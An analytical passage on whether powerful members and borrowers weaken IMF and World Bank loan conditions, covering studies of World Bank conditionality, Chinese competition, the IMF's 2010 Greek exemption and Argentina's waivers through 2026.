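As with the IMF, the number of conditions does not show how demanding they are. In *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, Winter, Cormier and colleagues (2025) used software to rate how demanding the text of each loan's conditions was. They found little evidence that powerful members generally influenced this, and pointed to the Bank's bureaucracy instead. Cormier and Manger (2021) had similarly found that the Bank's research and policy priorities explained the content of its conditions at least as well as measures of donors'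 or borrowers' interests did. Countries close to the United States seem to get fewer World Bank conditions, but it is quite uncertain whether they get easier ones.

### Borrowers with another lender

A borrower may not need a patron to avoid a lender's conditions if it can borrow elsewhere. When Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction, on condition that the government open its finances to scrutiny and stop using oil as security for short-term loans. Angola instead took a $2 billion loan from China, secured on oil and repayable over 17 years.

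Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, asks whether competition from new donors made the Bank less demanding. The study covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. It relates the average number of conditions on a country's World Bank loans to the aid the country received the year before from China, India, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and from established donors such as the United States and France. The figures for Chinese aid start in 2000 and rely on media reports.

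Countries that received more Chinese aid had fewer World Bank conditions. Aid from the established donors did not have this effect, and after 2000 French and British aid was associated with more conditions. Hernandez puts the reduction for Chinese aid at 15 or 16 percent, but the size is doubtful. He attributes it in one place to a percentage-point increase in aid and in another to a "log-point" increase, which would make aid about 2.7 times as large. The tables appear to list effects in numbers of conditions, and the entry for China is about 0.15, so the 15 percent may be 0.15 of one condition. If the entry for France were also read as a percentage, a 1 percent rise in French aid would more than triple the number of conditions, which is absurd. The effect of Chinese aid was also not statistically significant in one version with fewer control variables. At most, the study gives some reason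 to think that competition from China reduces conditions.

Clark and Dolan found no effect of Chinese aid in their worldwide data. McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, argues that the Bank will make concessions only if it believes that the borrower could really turn to China. She studied 807 World Bank policy loans from 2004 to 2017 and measured how credible that option was by how closely a country voted with China at the UN and how many Chinese projects it already had. Loans had fewer conditions when either measure was higher. The difference was especially large for reforms of public administration, which often require openness that authoritarian governments dislike. A country one standard deviation less aligned with China accepted 1.1 more of these conditions, compared with an average of 2.1 in loans that included any. Closeness to the United States also reduced conditions, so a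 borrower could gain from either relationship.

Older lenders can keep leverage over a borrower even when a rival makes it an offer. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo was negotiating a $9.2 billion deal with China, worth at least 90 percent of Congo's GDP, in which Chinese companies would build infrastructure in return for mining rights. Under the deal, Congo would have lost a large debt reduction from the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments. These lenders had leverage because they held debts that China could not forgive. Congo cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the use of mining assets as security.

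### Borrowers the Bank needs

The Bank itself may also depend on a borrower. "The World Bank needs India more than India needs it," an Indian official said. The Bank raises much of its money by selling bonds, which it can do cheaply because it has the highest credit rating. Large countries with sound finances help protect that rating because they can absorb big loans and will very probably repay them. The interest they pay adds to the Bank's capital and helps fund lending to poor countries. These large borrowers can also borrow elsewhere, which weakens any threat to withhold a loan.

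The official's remark appears in Zheng (2023), in *The Bargaining Power of Borrower Countries and the World Bank’s Conditionality*, which tests the idea on 944 policy loans with 8,609 conditions from 2005 to 2021. Zheng defines a "premier borrower" as a country with more than 50 million people and an investment-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. Each condition gets a score between 60 and 100. It earns ten extra points for each of four features:

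- It requires a change in the law.
- It applies to the whole country and is not a pilot scheme.
- It concerns corruption or a painful economic reform, such as privatization.
- It sets a specific target or deadline.

Conditions for premier borrowers scored between 1.5 and 4.5 points lower than others, depending on the control variables, and 3.3 points lower with nearly all of them included. A 3.3-point difference is equivalent to removing one demanding feature from one in three conditions. Neither size nor a good credit rating clearly had this effect alone. Contrary to most earlier work, Zheng also found that countries voting with the United States received stricter conditions, which is another reason to distrust simple counts.

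The scoring may exaggerate how gently the Bank treats large countries. Both of China's policy loans in the period were for local areas, as were 20 of Brazil's 26 and 15 of India's 23. Zheng counts local conditions as lenient, but a reform in one Indian state can affect more people than a national reform in most borrowing countries. The method also compares each country with itself over time, so the estimate depends on the few large countries that gained or lost an investment-grade rating. A country that has just gained that rating may simply need less reform.

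Guven (2016) reached a similar conclusion by examining recent lending to the Bank's seven largest borrowers of all time: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey. These countries sustain the Bank's finances, and Guven found that the Bank had adjusted its projects to lighten the policy demands on them and suit their strategies.

Large borrowers' leverage is limited because rating agencies penalize the Bank for lending too much to a few countries. Zheng also acknowledges that the data cannot show whether large borrowers demand easier terms or the Bank offers them to keep its customers. China openly threatened to stop borrowing when it opposed an anti-corruption campaign pushed by Paul Wolfowitz, the Bank's president from 2005 to 2007.

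## The IMF's limits on very large loans and the Greek exception of 2010

Lenders can foresee that they will be tempted to make exceptions for important borrowers. To guard against this, in 2002 the IMF adopted the exceptional access framework, a set of tests for loans above its normal limits. The board could agree on the tests while no particular country was waiting for the money. In 2010 Greece failed one of them, and the board changed that test in the same decision that approved the loan.

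### What the framework required

The IMF normally limits a country's borrowing to a multiple of its quota. Before 2002 it could exceed the limit in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase it had deliberately left undefined, and it did so in eleven arrangements between 1995 and 2002. Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*, a paper for the Independent Evaluation Office, traces the 2002 framework for such loans to worries about these arrangements. IMF staff warned in 2002 that this discretion exposed the IMF to pressure to lend even when the program would probably fail and the country's debts were unsustainable. The framework was also meant to reduce moral hazard among private creditors, who might lend carelessly if they expected an IMF rescue to ensure their repayment. The journalist Paul Blustein (2015), in *Laid Low*, calls it the "No More Argentinas rule", after Argentina's 2001 rescue, which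 ended in default within months.

By the end of 2009, a country could borrow above the limits only if it met four criteria:

- It needed more foreign currency than a loan within the normal limits could provide.
- A "rigorous and systematic analysis" showed a high probability that its public debt was sustainable in the medium term.
- It had prospects of borrowing from private investors again while it still owed the IMF money.
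- Its program had a reasonably strong prospect of success, given the government's plans and its political and institutional capacity to carry them out.

Staff also had to consult the board early and evaluate each program within a year of its end.

For Greece, the IMF treated debt as sustainable if it would stop growing relative to the economy and then start to fall. The basic arithmetic is:

debt ratio next year = debt ratio this year × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus

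Suppose a country owes 130 percent of GDP, about what Greece owed at the end of 2009, and pays 5 percent interest. If its GDP, not adjusted for inflation, grows by 3 percent, a primary surplus (the budget surplus before interest payments) of about 2.5 percent of GDP keeps the debt-to-GDP ratio steady. If GDP shrinks by 5 percent and there is no primary surplus, the ratio rises by almost 14 percentage points in a year. Budget cuts raise the surplus but can also shrink the economy, so whether the debt looks sustainable depends heavily on the growth forecast.

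A country that failed the debt test could still qualify by restructuring its debt, which means getting creditors to accept smaller or later payments. The test was aimed at bondholders as much as at governments, because without a restructuring the IMF's money would go to repay existing creditors and the country would owe official lenders instead.

When the IMF designed the framework, it considered whether the danger of a crisis spreading to other countries should affect decisions on very large loans. The 2002 staff paper concluded that this danger should be neither necessary nor sufficient for such a loan. Many directors feared that a criterion of this kind would favor larger members. They accepted that the IMF should be ready to lend more when a crisis had regional or systemic effects, but only if the country met the other criteria.

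### How Greece failed the debt test

In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5 percent of GDP, more than three times the previous estimate. Investors demanded ever higher interest, and a large debt payment was due on May 19, 2010. In April the euro area governments decided to bring the IMF into a rescue worth €110 billion, of which the IMF would lend €30 billion. According to the IMF's *Greece* (2013), the evaluation that the framework required, the IMF's loan equaled 3,212 percent of Greece's quota, compared with a normal limit of 600 percent. It was the largest IMF program relative to quota up to that time.

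By then the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and several governments had ruled out a restructuring, and Greece had accepted this as a condition of European help. According to figures Blustein cites, French banks had €60 billion at risk in Greece and German banks €35 billion. European banks also held large amounts of other euro area governments' bonds, which might have lost value if Greece restructured. The ECB was keeping Greek banks alive with loans secured mainly on Greek government bonds, and its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, held that this support would end if Greece defaulted on them. The United States was also worried about a restructuring, because its banks had $3.6 trillion at risk in European banks.

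A few IMF officials explored a restructuring anyway. They met secretly with German and French finance ministry officials at a Washington hotel and presented an analysis suggesting that Greece's debt could easily grow out of control. The Germans were fairly receptive but the French were not, and the talks ended without a result.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported in its 2016 evaluation that the IMF's senior officials were almost evenly split over whether to restructure Greece's debt. Some thought Greece could manage without a restructuring. Others doubted it and wanted an orderly restructuring at once. A third group shared the doubts but thought a restructuring was either impossible in the time available or too dangerous.

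The department that checks loans against IMF policy refused to certify a high probability that Greece's debt was sustainable. Sending the loan to the board without its signature would have been extremely awkward. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's managing director, had not heard of the rule before, according to Blustein, and would not force anyone to sign. As a compromise, the staff agreed to describe the debt as sustainable, but not with high probability, and to add an exemption to the rule for cases with "a high risk of international systemic spillovers". Few of them may have believed this description. Most of the officials interviewed for Schadler's paper thought the debt was either sustainable or unsustainable, not somewhere in between.

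### The board meeting of May 9, 2010

The directors received the proposal in a 136-page staff report, the IMF's *Greece* (2010), dated four days before they met. The rule change took up three sentences in a routine assessment of the criteria, ending with the provision that the approach would "also be available in similar cases". In mid-April staff had told the board that Greece provisionally met all four criteria, and the evaluators found no written evidence that anyone corrected that statement before the report came out.

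René Weber, who represented Switzerland and seven other countries, noticed the passage when he read the report, and at the meeting he asked whether staff had "silently" changed the policy. Paulo Nogueira Batista of Brazil wanted a separate decision on the change, and a few directors preferred a one-time exception for Greece. The IMF's lawyers replied that the board had no power to exempt one country from a general policy, and a staff member added that doing so would violate the principle of uniform treatment. Directors therefore could not approve the loan without also approving a permanent change to the policy. None voted against the loan or abstained, though one later said he had felt "cornered".

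It is unclear how many directors knew of the change beforehand. Some told Blustein they had been well aware of it, but those interviewed for Schadler's paper could not remember any warning.

Many directors also doubted that the program would work. Reuters' *Technocrats in crisis* (2015), based on the board's minutes, reports that nearly half of the 24 directors had doubts. An earlier Wall Street Journal account, cited by Greek Reporter, says that almost a third, representing more than 40 non-European countries, raised major objections. Nogueira Batista called the loan "a bailout of Greece's private debt holders", and Argentina's director thought it might well leave Greece worse off. John Lipsky, the IMF's second-in-command, who chaired the meeting, told the directors, "There is no Plan B."

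To reassure the others, the Dutch, French and German directors passed on commitments from their countries' banks to keep most of their money in Greece. This account comes from a leaked summary of the meeting described by The Press Project, a Greek news site. Foreign investors' holdings of Greek government debt fell sharply over the next two years.

### Why the rule gave way so easily

The rule restricted only the executive board, which had written it. A majority large enough to approve a loan could also change the conditions for approving it. According to the evaluators, members with most of the votes preferred to lend without a restructuring, so the rule could not prevent the loan unless they chose to follow it.

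The lawyers' strict reading made the damage last longer. The board could not make an exception for one country alone, so the emergency exemption created for Greece became available to any later borrower whose troubles might spread to other countries.

Still, the rule had some effect. Staff refused to sign a statement they thought false, which forced the IMF to admit its doubts in writing. The compulsory evaluation then publicly described much of what had gone wrong. A separate vote or a notice period would have made it harder to pass the change without scrutiny, and a larger required majority might have blocked it. But a rule that the board cannot change quickly could also prevent a loan needed to stop a panic. Schadler has raised the possibility of an independent body that would judge whether a country can pay its debts before the IMF decides on a loan. Blustein wants directors from the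 euro area to abstain from votes on loans to euro-area countries.

European governments do not seem to have asked for the rule change. Both official studies describe it as the IMF's own idea, and many of the government officials interviewed were not fully aware that the framework existed. But the governments had insisted on a rescue without a restructuring, and the IMF then changed its rule to permit one, so the record of the amendment understates their influence.

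The IMF also had its own reasons to lend. It had made few rescue loans in the years before 2008, and people had begun to ask whether the world still needed it. Strauss-Kahn told Blustein that leaving the crisis to the Europeans would have been "lethal" to the IMF. The Greek loan therefore fits both Stone's account, in which powerful members weaken enforcement, and Vaubel's, in which the IMF itself wants to lend.

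### Whether the exception was worth making

The case for the loan rests on the harm a Greek default might have done. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers had set off a worldwide panic less than two years earlier, and until the weekend of the board meeting the euro area had not agreed to create a fund to protect its other indebted members. Two legal experts argued that Greece could restructure its debts in five to six months, but the next large payment was ten days away. A default would also have forced Greece to eliminate its primary deficit, roughly a tenth of GDP in 2009, almost immediately. The IMF concluded in its 2013 evaluation that the danger of contagion had made the program "a necessity".

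The same evaluation accepts much of the criticism. It calls the program a "holding operation" and says an early restructuring would have been better for Greece. The delay let private creditors reduce their holdings while official lenders replaced them, "leaving taxpayers and the official sector on the hook". The growth forecast that made the debt look sustainable was also far too optimistic.

| | Forecast in May 2010 | Outcome |
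|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP, 2009 to 2012 | −5.5% | −17.8% |
| Public debt at the end of 2011 | 133% of GDP | 170% of GDP |
| Return to borrowing from investors | Mid-2012 | Only briefly, in 2014 |

Greece's failure to keep its promises explains only part of this. It was slow to privatize and to reform its labor and product markets. But Schadler notes that the government cut its deficit by only slightly less than agreed, and that the collapse in GDP did far more to raise the debt ratio. The IMF had assumed that each euro of budget cuts would reduce output by half a euro, and later doubled that estimate for Greece.

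In March 2012 Greece's private creditors took losses of roughly 60 to 75 percent, depending on the calculation, and the markets barely reacted. Critics cite this as evidence that the fears of 2010 were exaggerated. The comparison is not quite fair, because by 2012 the euro area had a rescue fund, the ECB had lent banks large sums, and investors had been expecting losses for months. The restructuring also hurt Greece's own banks, which held about €40 billion of government bonds. The losses wiped out their capital, and the government needed an estimated €50 billion to rescue them.

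The IMF never worked out how an orderly restructuring would have affected other countries. One staff analysis from December 2009 examined a default on 80 percent of Greece's foreign liabilities with creditors recovering nothing, a much more severe event than a negotiated deal. Staff also did not compare the risks of restructuring with those of not restructuring. The exemption required a high risk of spillovers, but the IMF had no agreed way to measure that risk.

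The delay in restructuring Greece's debt after May 2010 is harder to defend than the original loan. Four days after the board meeting, Strauss-Kahn privately told Greece's representative at the IMF that the country needed an early restructuring, perhaps by September. The IMF did not press Europe for one because Strauss-Kahn believed the Europeans would exclude the IMF if it did. The IMF also left its growth forecasts almost unchanged until December 2011. In July 2011 its staff wrote that the direct effects of a Greek debt operation on other countries could be manageable with proper safeguards, and they invoked the exemption again in the same review.

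### Later use and removal

Several directors had asked to discuss the new exemption again soon, but the board did not discuss it for three years. In the meantime, the IMF used it to lend to Ireland and Portugal, and in every later review of the Greek, Irish and Portuguese loans. It used the exemption again in March 2012 to approve a second loan to Greece, even though private creditors had by then largely agreed to take losses.

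The board abolished the exemption on January 20, 2016. The IMF (2016) explained that postponing a solution put the borrower's recovery and the IMF's money at risk and encouraged reckless lending. Postponement also might not stop contagion, since investors would still worry about the debt.

The decision also had a political cause. In August 2015 Reuters reported that the United States wanted to keep the exemption. But Congress had been holding up a reform of IMF quotas that the American government badly wanted. When Congress passed the reform that December, the law required the government to seek the exemption's repeal and to notify Congress at least seven days before any board vote on a very large loan, as MercoPress (2015) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *IMF Reform Moves Forward* described the commitment to seek repeal as one of the concessions needed to pass the reform.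 A year later the US Treasury's *Annual Report on Lending, Surveillance, and Technical Assistance Policies* (2016) told Congress that the board had acted "with active U.S. support".

Congress could change the American position because it controlled something the government wanted. IMF staff had already proposed dropping the exemption in 2014, so Congress was not solely responsible for the repeal.

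The rule that replaced it distinguishes three cases.

| IMF's judgment of the debt | What a very large loan requires |
|---|---|
| Sustainable with high probability | A strong program, with existing debts paid on time |
| Sustainable, but not with high probability | Money or concessions from others that improve the outlook, such as creditors agreeing to wait longer |
| Unsustainable | A restructuring or very generous official financing that makes the debt sustainable with high probability |

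If even a short delay in paying private creditors would cause unmanageable damage, the IMF can still lend without requiring one. Other governments must then provide money on terms easy enough to improve the country's debt outlook. In 2010 European governments charged Greece relatively high interest, partly to show that they were not subsidizing it. Under the new rule they would probably have had to offer better terms, so the governments that wanted the exception would have borne more of its cost. But the IMF's directors said they would apply these requirements flexibly and might accept political commitments before the details were settled. The judgment about the debt also still depends on a forecast.

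The IMF was stricter with Greece in later years. It paid out only about $14 billion of the $33 billion it had promised in 2012, and nothing after May 2014. Greece missed payments to the IMF in June 2015 but made them up within three weeks. When Europe organized a third rescue that summer, the IMF refused to join without substantial debt relief, and at the end of 2016 it was still giving Greece only technical advice. Refusing was less risky by then because most of Greece's debt was owed to official lenders and Europe was willing to provide the money itself.

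### The 2024 evaluation

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined the policy again in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024), which drew on 38 very large loan arrangements, including Argentina's in 2018. The IMF had changed the policy three times, in 2009, 2010 and 2016, but had formally reviewed it only once, in 2004. The evaluation found that forecasts for these programs tended to be too optimistic. It also found that the programs had not fully resolved the borrowers' debt problems or attracted as much private money as the IMF had hoped, and that the policy may at times have delayed a solution. These problems resemble those in Greece, so abolishing the exemption does not seem to have solved them.

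Opinions differ on how serious this is. The IMF's directors supported all five of the evaluation's recommendations, which included regular reviews and clearer justification of loans to the board. According to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), they also said that the IMF had sought "a generally good balance between rules and flexibility". The Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and World Bank, sees the evaluation as evidence that the IMF applied the policy inconsistently and under political pressure (*New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over-optimism*, 2025). In *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2025), Sean Hagan argues that the policy is not working. He was the IMF's general counsel in 2010 and sided with the staff who refused to certify Greece's debt.

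Very large IMF loans often lead to further loans, and in recent years this has concentrated the IMF's lending in Argentina, Egypt and Ukraine. (To lend to Ukraine, the IMF changed a related rule in 2023 to allow loans to countries facing exceptional uncertainty.) The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office warns that this concentration affects how the IMF deals with these countries, because the IMF wants to keep them from falling behind on their payments. A country that owes the IMF enough can therefore become too important for the IMF to cut off, even without a patron.

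## Argentina, refused in 2001 and repeatedly waived since 2018

Argentina is the IMF's largest debtor. In April 2026 it owed more than $57 billion, or 34.5 percent of the IMF's outstanding loans, according to MercoPress. In December 2001 the IMF withheld a payment to Argentina, and the country defaulted within three weeks. In recent years the IMF has repeatedly paid Argentina after the country missed important targets. Comparing one borrower at different times avoids some of the problems of comparing Russia with Poland, although Argentina's governments, its economy and the IMF's rules also changed over that period.

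### December 2001

In 1991 Argentina fixed the value of its peso at one US dollar. This ended years of extreme inflation, but the government could no longer print money to cover its deficits, so it covered them by borrowing, much of it abroad. A recession began in 1998, and by late 2000 investors were demanding interest rates that the government could not afford for long.

The IMF approved a loan of about $7 billion to Argentina in March 2000, doubled it in January 2001, and raised it to almost $22 billion that September. Argentina missed budget targets during this period, and the IMF waived them.

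The IMF had several reasons to keep lending to Argentina. Argentina was one of the largest issuers of emerging-market bonds, so a default might have spread to Brazil and other countries. It had also been a showcase for the reforms the IMF recommended in the 1990s. Abandoning the fixed exchange rate could bankrupt people and companies that had borrowed in dollars. The United States regarded Argentina as a friend and had named it a major non-NATO ally in 1998.

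The administration of George W. Bush, which took office in January 2001, was more skeptical of large rescues than its predecessor. Its Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, complained in public about spending the money of American "plumbers and carpenters" on Argentina. The administration still supported the September increase in the IMF's loan, but it wanted up to $3 billion of the money reserved for a debt restructuring. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command during the rescues of the 1990s, left at the end of August. In November his successor, Anne Krueger, proposed a bankruptcy-like procedure for governments.

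The expected damage from a default had also fallen. Investors had had months to sell their Argentine bonds, and that autumn Brazil's bonds recovered while Argentina's kept falling.

At the end of November, Argentines rushed to withdraw their bank deposits, and the government limited cash withdrawals. On December 5 the IMF announced that it could not complete its review, and it withheld about $1.3 billion. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on December 20 after deadly riots, and three days later his interim successor announced that Argentina would stop paying its foreign creditors. The government gave up the fixed exchange rate in January, and the economy shrank by about 11 percent in 2002.

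The refusal probably determined only the timing of Argentina's default. The withheld payment was tiny compared with a public debt of more than $140 billion. In its 2004 evaluation, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office mainly criticized the earlier payments, concluding that the IMF had supported weak policies for too long. It recommended that the IMF agree on "stop-loss rules", or criteria for deciding that a strategy has failed, at the start of a crisis.

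In the same weeks, the IMF was preparing another large loan to Turkey, which borders Iraq and whose help the United States wanted in Afghanistan. The IMF approved $16 billion in February 2002. The contrast with Argentina looks political, but Turkey's program also had better prospects because the country had already floated its currency and begun to clean up its banks.

Argentina still owed the IMF about $14 billion, and this debt soon gave it some leverage. In January 2003, under pressure from G7 governments, the IMF agreed to a short loan that mainly allowed Argentina to postpone or cover its payments to the IMF. That September Argentina missed a $2.9 billion payment to the IMF, and a day later the two sides announced a three-year program with fairly mild budget targets. In January 2006 Argentina repaid everything it owed the IMF.

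### The record loan of 2018

Argentina therefore owed the IMF nothing when it asked for help in May 2018. Its pro-business president, Mauricio Macri, had been borrowing heavily abroad to avoid sudden budget cuts, and investors had begun to pull out. In June the IMF approved a loan of $50 billion, the largest in its history. The peso kept falling, and in October the IMF increased the loan to $56.3 billion, according to Reuters.

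IMF staff judged Argentina's debt to be sustainable, but not with high probability. That is the middle category of the 2016 rule on very large loans, and it does not require a debt restructuring. The program included neither a restructuring nor controls on capital outflows.

The IMF's evaluation, which its board discussed in December 2021, found that the program had failed to meet its objectives. The program was too fragile for the problems it faced, and the Argentine government had ruled out two potentially critical measures, a debt operation and controls on capital flows. The IMF reached a similar verdict on Greece, although there it was mainly other European governments that ruled out a restructuring in 2010.

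As in Greece, official lending replaced private lending. During 2019, Argentina's federal debt to the IMF rose from $28.3 billion to $44.1 billion, while its debt to private creditors fell from $148.0 billion to $133.1 billion, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation*. The government restructured much of the remaining private debt in 2020.

The evidence that the United States influenced the loan varies in quality:

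- **Public record.** President Donald Trump issued a statement in September 2018 expressing confidence in Macri and supporting his talks with the IMF, which were then about enlarging the loan.
- **A participant's account.** Mauricio Claver-Carone, who had represented the United States at the IMF in 2018, said in 2020 that Washington had pushed for the loan when some European members were reluctant. He was in a position to know, but he was also a political appointee describing his own side's achievement.
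- **Allegation.** Macri's opponents, including his successor Alberto Fernández, said that the purpose of the loan was to get Macri reelected. The size and timing of the payments are consistent with this, but they would also fit an honest attempt to stop a panic.

Argentina kept some of its promises. The IMF completed four reviews, and at the later ones it found that the government had met its main budget targets. Macri lost a nationwide primary badly in August 2019, the peso collapsed, and his government postponed debt payments and brought back currency controls. The IMF then withheld the $5.4 billion that Argentina had expected in September. Fernández won the presidency in October and did not want the rest of the money, so the long gap before the IMF's next payment is weak evidence of how the IMF punishes borrowers.

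### Lending to repay the earlier loan

Argentina could not repay the 2018 loan on schedule. In March 2022 the IMF approved a new program of about $44 billion, almost exactly what Argentina already owed it, to cover the repayments. This is the defensive lending that critics of the World Bank describe. According to LatinNews, the IMF had paid out about $23.5 billion by the third review in December 2022.

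A severe drought then cut Argentina's farm exports, and the government spent more than it had agreed. The IMF (2023) combined the fifth and sixth reviews and announced in July 2023 that completing them would release about $7.5 billion. The board approved the payment in August, although Argentina had missed its main targets for June. The economy minister, Sergio Massa, was running for president, and critics saw the payment as help for his campaign. Without it, however, Argentina might have missed its own payments to the IMF.

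Massa lost to Javier Milei, who had campaigned on cutting spending. By then the program was far off track. In January 2024 the IMF granted more waivers and paid $4.7 billion, based on the new government's first steps. These waivers were easier to justify than the previous one, because Milei cut spending drastically and the next results were good. Central Banking's *IMF reaches staff-level agreement with Argentina on EFF* reported that Argentina met all its targets at the eighth review.

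### The 2025 program

In April 2025 the IMF (2025) announced an agreement on another $20 billion over four years, equal to 479 percent of Argentina's quota. The board approved it within days and paid $12 billion immediately, before Argentina had to meet any of the new program's targets. Milei needed the dollars to lift most currency controls and let the peso move within a band, but the early payment left the IMF with much less money to withhold later.

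The two main targets were a minimum budget surplus before interest payments and a minimum change in net foreign currency reserves, which exclude most of what the central bank has borrowed. Argentina has generally met the first and missed the second by wide margins. The 2025 figures and June 2026 targets below come from the IMF's staff report of May 2026, and the June 2026 results come from the Argentine press. The reserve figures are changes since the end of 2024, with the targets adjusted under the program's formulas.

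| Review | Target | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, July 2025 | Reserves up at least $0.2 billion by mid-June 2025 | Down $3.3 billion | Waiver; later targets changed; about $2 billion paid |
| | Surplus of at least 6.1 trillion pesos by May 2025 | 6.9 trillion | Met |
| Second, May 2026 | Reserves down no more than $1.6 billion by December 2025 | Down $12.1 billion | Waiver; next target lowered; about $1 billion paid |
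| | Surplus of at least 10.9 trillion pesos in 2025 | 11.8 trillion | Met |
| Third, due before the board in mid-December 2026 | Reserves down no more than $8.6 billion by June 2026 | Reportedly met | About $0.9 billion awaiting approval |
| | Surplus of at least 6.9 trillion pesos in the first half of 2026 | Reportedly 6.3 trillion | Awaiting the board |

At the first review, the IMF (2025) acknowledged that Argentina had missed the reserve target but called its implementation of the program "strong". The title of the staff report, *Argentina* (IMF 2025), lists requests for a waiver, a new payment schedule and modified targets.

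The second review took longer and had "dragged on for months" before staff and the government agreed in April 2026, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *IMF reaches agreement with Argentina on loan programme review* (2026). Argentina went almost ten months without an IMF payment, but this was not much of a punishment because it had already received about $14 billion and could raise money elsewhere.

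By December 2025 reserves were roughly $10 billion below the minimum. The IMF staff blamed earlier delays in building reserves and a rush by Argentines to buy dollars before the October midterm elections. They justified the waiver by citing later developments, including a new program under which the central bank buys dollars every day. The bank had bought about $7.5 billion by early May.

The board also lowered the next target, for June 2026, by $11.8 billion. Reserves had been required to be $3.2 billion higher than at the end of 2024, but could now be $8.6 billion lower. When staff proposed the change in early May, reserves had risen by about $4.8 billion since December and were more than $1 billion above the new minimum, so Argentina only had to keep them from falling below it over the next two months.

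Holding Argentina to the old target would have required reserves to rise by more than $15 billion in six months, which was hardly realistic. But Stone's model also predicts that a lender will ask an important borrower for only some improvement. Even the limit for December 2026 would leave reserves $4.1 billion below their level two years earlier.

### Support from the US Treasury

The United States was unusually open about its support for Argentina in 2025. As Argentines bought dollars that September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the country a "systemically important U.S. ally" and promised to do what was needed. In October the Treasury bought pesos in the market and agreed to a $20 billion swap line, which would let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars and reverse the trade later. While hosting Milei, Trump said the United States would not be generous if Milei's side lost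 the midterm elections, which it went on to win comfortably.

The American swap line was documented political support for a particular government, but it did not use IMF money and does not prove that Washington also asked the IMF for a waiver. Argentina used only $2.5 billion of the line and repaid it in late December by drawing the same amount from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

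The Treasury's help changed the IMF's position. IMF staff called the help unprecedented and credited it with helping to stabilize the economy. Without it, Argentina might have had to devalue sharply or ask the IMF for emergency money, and the missed reserve target would have been much harder to excuse. Staff also warned that swap lines "should not be a substitute" for policy changes.

### A lower surplus target, and a reported miss

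Milei's strongest claim to have kept the program on track was the budget, but in 2026 the IMF relaxed that target as well. Before the third review, Morales (2026) pointed out in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* that the expected surplus had fallen from 2.2 percent of GDP to 1.4 percent. IMF staff attributed the reduction to a lower estimate of interest costs. The government wants its overall budget to balance, so lower interest payments mean it needs a smaller surplus before interest. Congress had also voted for more spending on universities and disability pensions, and the government had cut taxes on farm exports.

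The minimum surplus required for the first half of 2026 fell from 8.5 trillion pesos to 6.9 trillion, but Argentina apparently still missed the target. La Arena's *El Gobierno incumplió meta con el FMI* (2026) put the surplus at 6.3 trillion pesos, about 570 billion short, and concluded that the government would probably need a waiver. Perfil (2026) also reported that Argentina had missed the budget target but met the reserves target.

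The economy minister, Luis Caputo, blamed the shortfall on a postponed deadline for income tax returns. If he was right, some of the money was just late, and a waiver would be easy to defend. The shortfall was about 8 percent of the new minimum and would have been about a quarter of the old one.

IMF staff and the government agreed on the third review on October 27, 2026. The board still had to approve a payment of about $869 million, according to Idiart (2026) in *El FMI aprobó la tercera revisión del acuerdo con la Argentina*. The next day Arbia (2026), in *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación*, wrote that Argentina had met both its budget and reserve targets, which conflicts with the July reports. The IMF's staff report should show which account is right and whether Argentina formally asked for a waiver. Perfil's *El FMI le puso fecha a la aprobación de los US$900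 millones* (2026) reported that IMF officials confirmed on December 3 that the board would meet in mid-December.

### The IMF's case for paying

The IMF can cite a good deal of success. Annual inflation fell from more than 200 percent in late 2023 to 31.5 percent at the end of 2025. Argentina ran a budget surplus before interest payments for two consecutive years, for the first time in nearly two decades. The poverty rate rose above 50 percent in early 2024, then fell below 30 percent by the third quarter of 2025. Congress passed a budget and a major labor law, and the government met all but two of its structural benchmarks. One of those two required it to close 31 special funds, and it had closed 29.

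A lender that halted loan payments over one missed target might have wrecked all this. Many countries get waivers, so Argentina's do not by themselves prove favoritism.

The missed target was important, however, because Argentina has to repay its debts in dollars, and a lack of dollars has caused many of its crises. IMF staff called rebuilding reserves a "critical area" and described performance through the end of 2025 as "mixed". The press release issued with their report said implementation had "remained strong".

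The budget results also look better than they are. In 2025 the government reported an overall surplus of 0.2 percent of GDP, which excludes interest that accumulates on some of its bonds until they mature. According to the staff report, including the part of this interest that exceeds inflation would turn the surplus into a deficit of about 0.8 percent. The Buenos Aires Herald's *IMF pushes for tax reform and faster reserve buildup* (2026) presented this as a rebuke to Milei. The omission does not affect whether Argentina met the IMF's target, which excludes all interest.

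As in 2018, IMF staff judged the debt to be sustainable but not with high probability. Part of their reasoning was that Argentina would still owe private creditors enough foreign currency debt after the program to make a restructuring worthwhile if one were needed. That protects the IMF, which normally gets its money back in full, but it is not very reassuring about the program.

### A patron or a large debt

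A patron's interest and the IMF's own exposure could each explain why the IMF kept lending. Argentina's record helps separate these explanations because the patron's interest and the IMF's exposure did not always rise and fall together.

| Decision | Debt to the IMF beforehand | American position | What the IMF did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | About $14 billion | Tired of rescues | Withheld the payment |
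| June 2018 | None | Friendly to Macri | Approved a record loan |
| August 2023 | $46 billion at the end of 2022 | No comparable public campaign | Paid despite missed targets |
| July 2025 and May 2026 | $41 billion at the end of 2024, $57 billion a year later | Openly behind Milei | Granted two waivers and eased targets |

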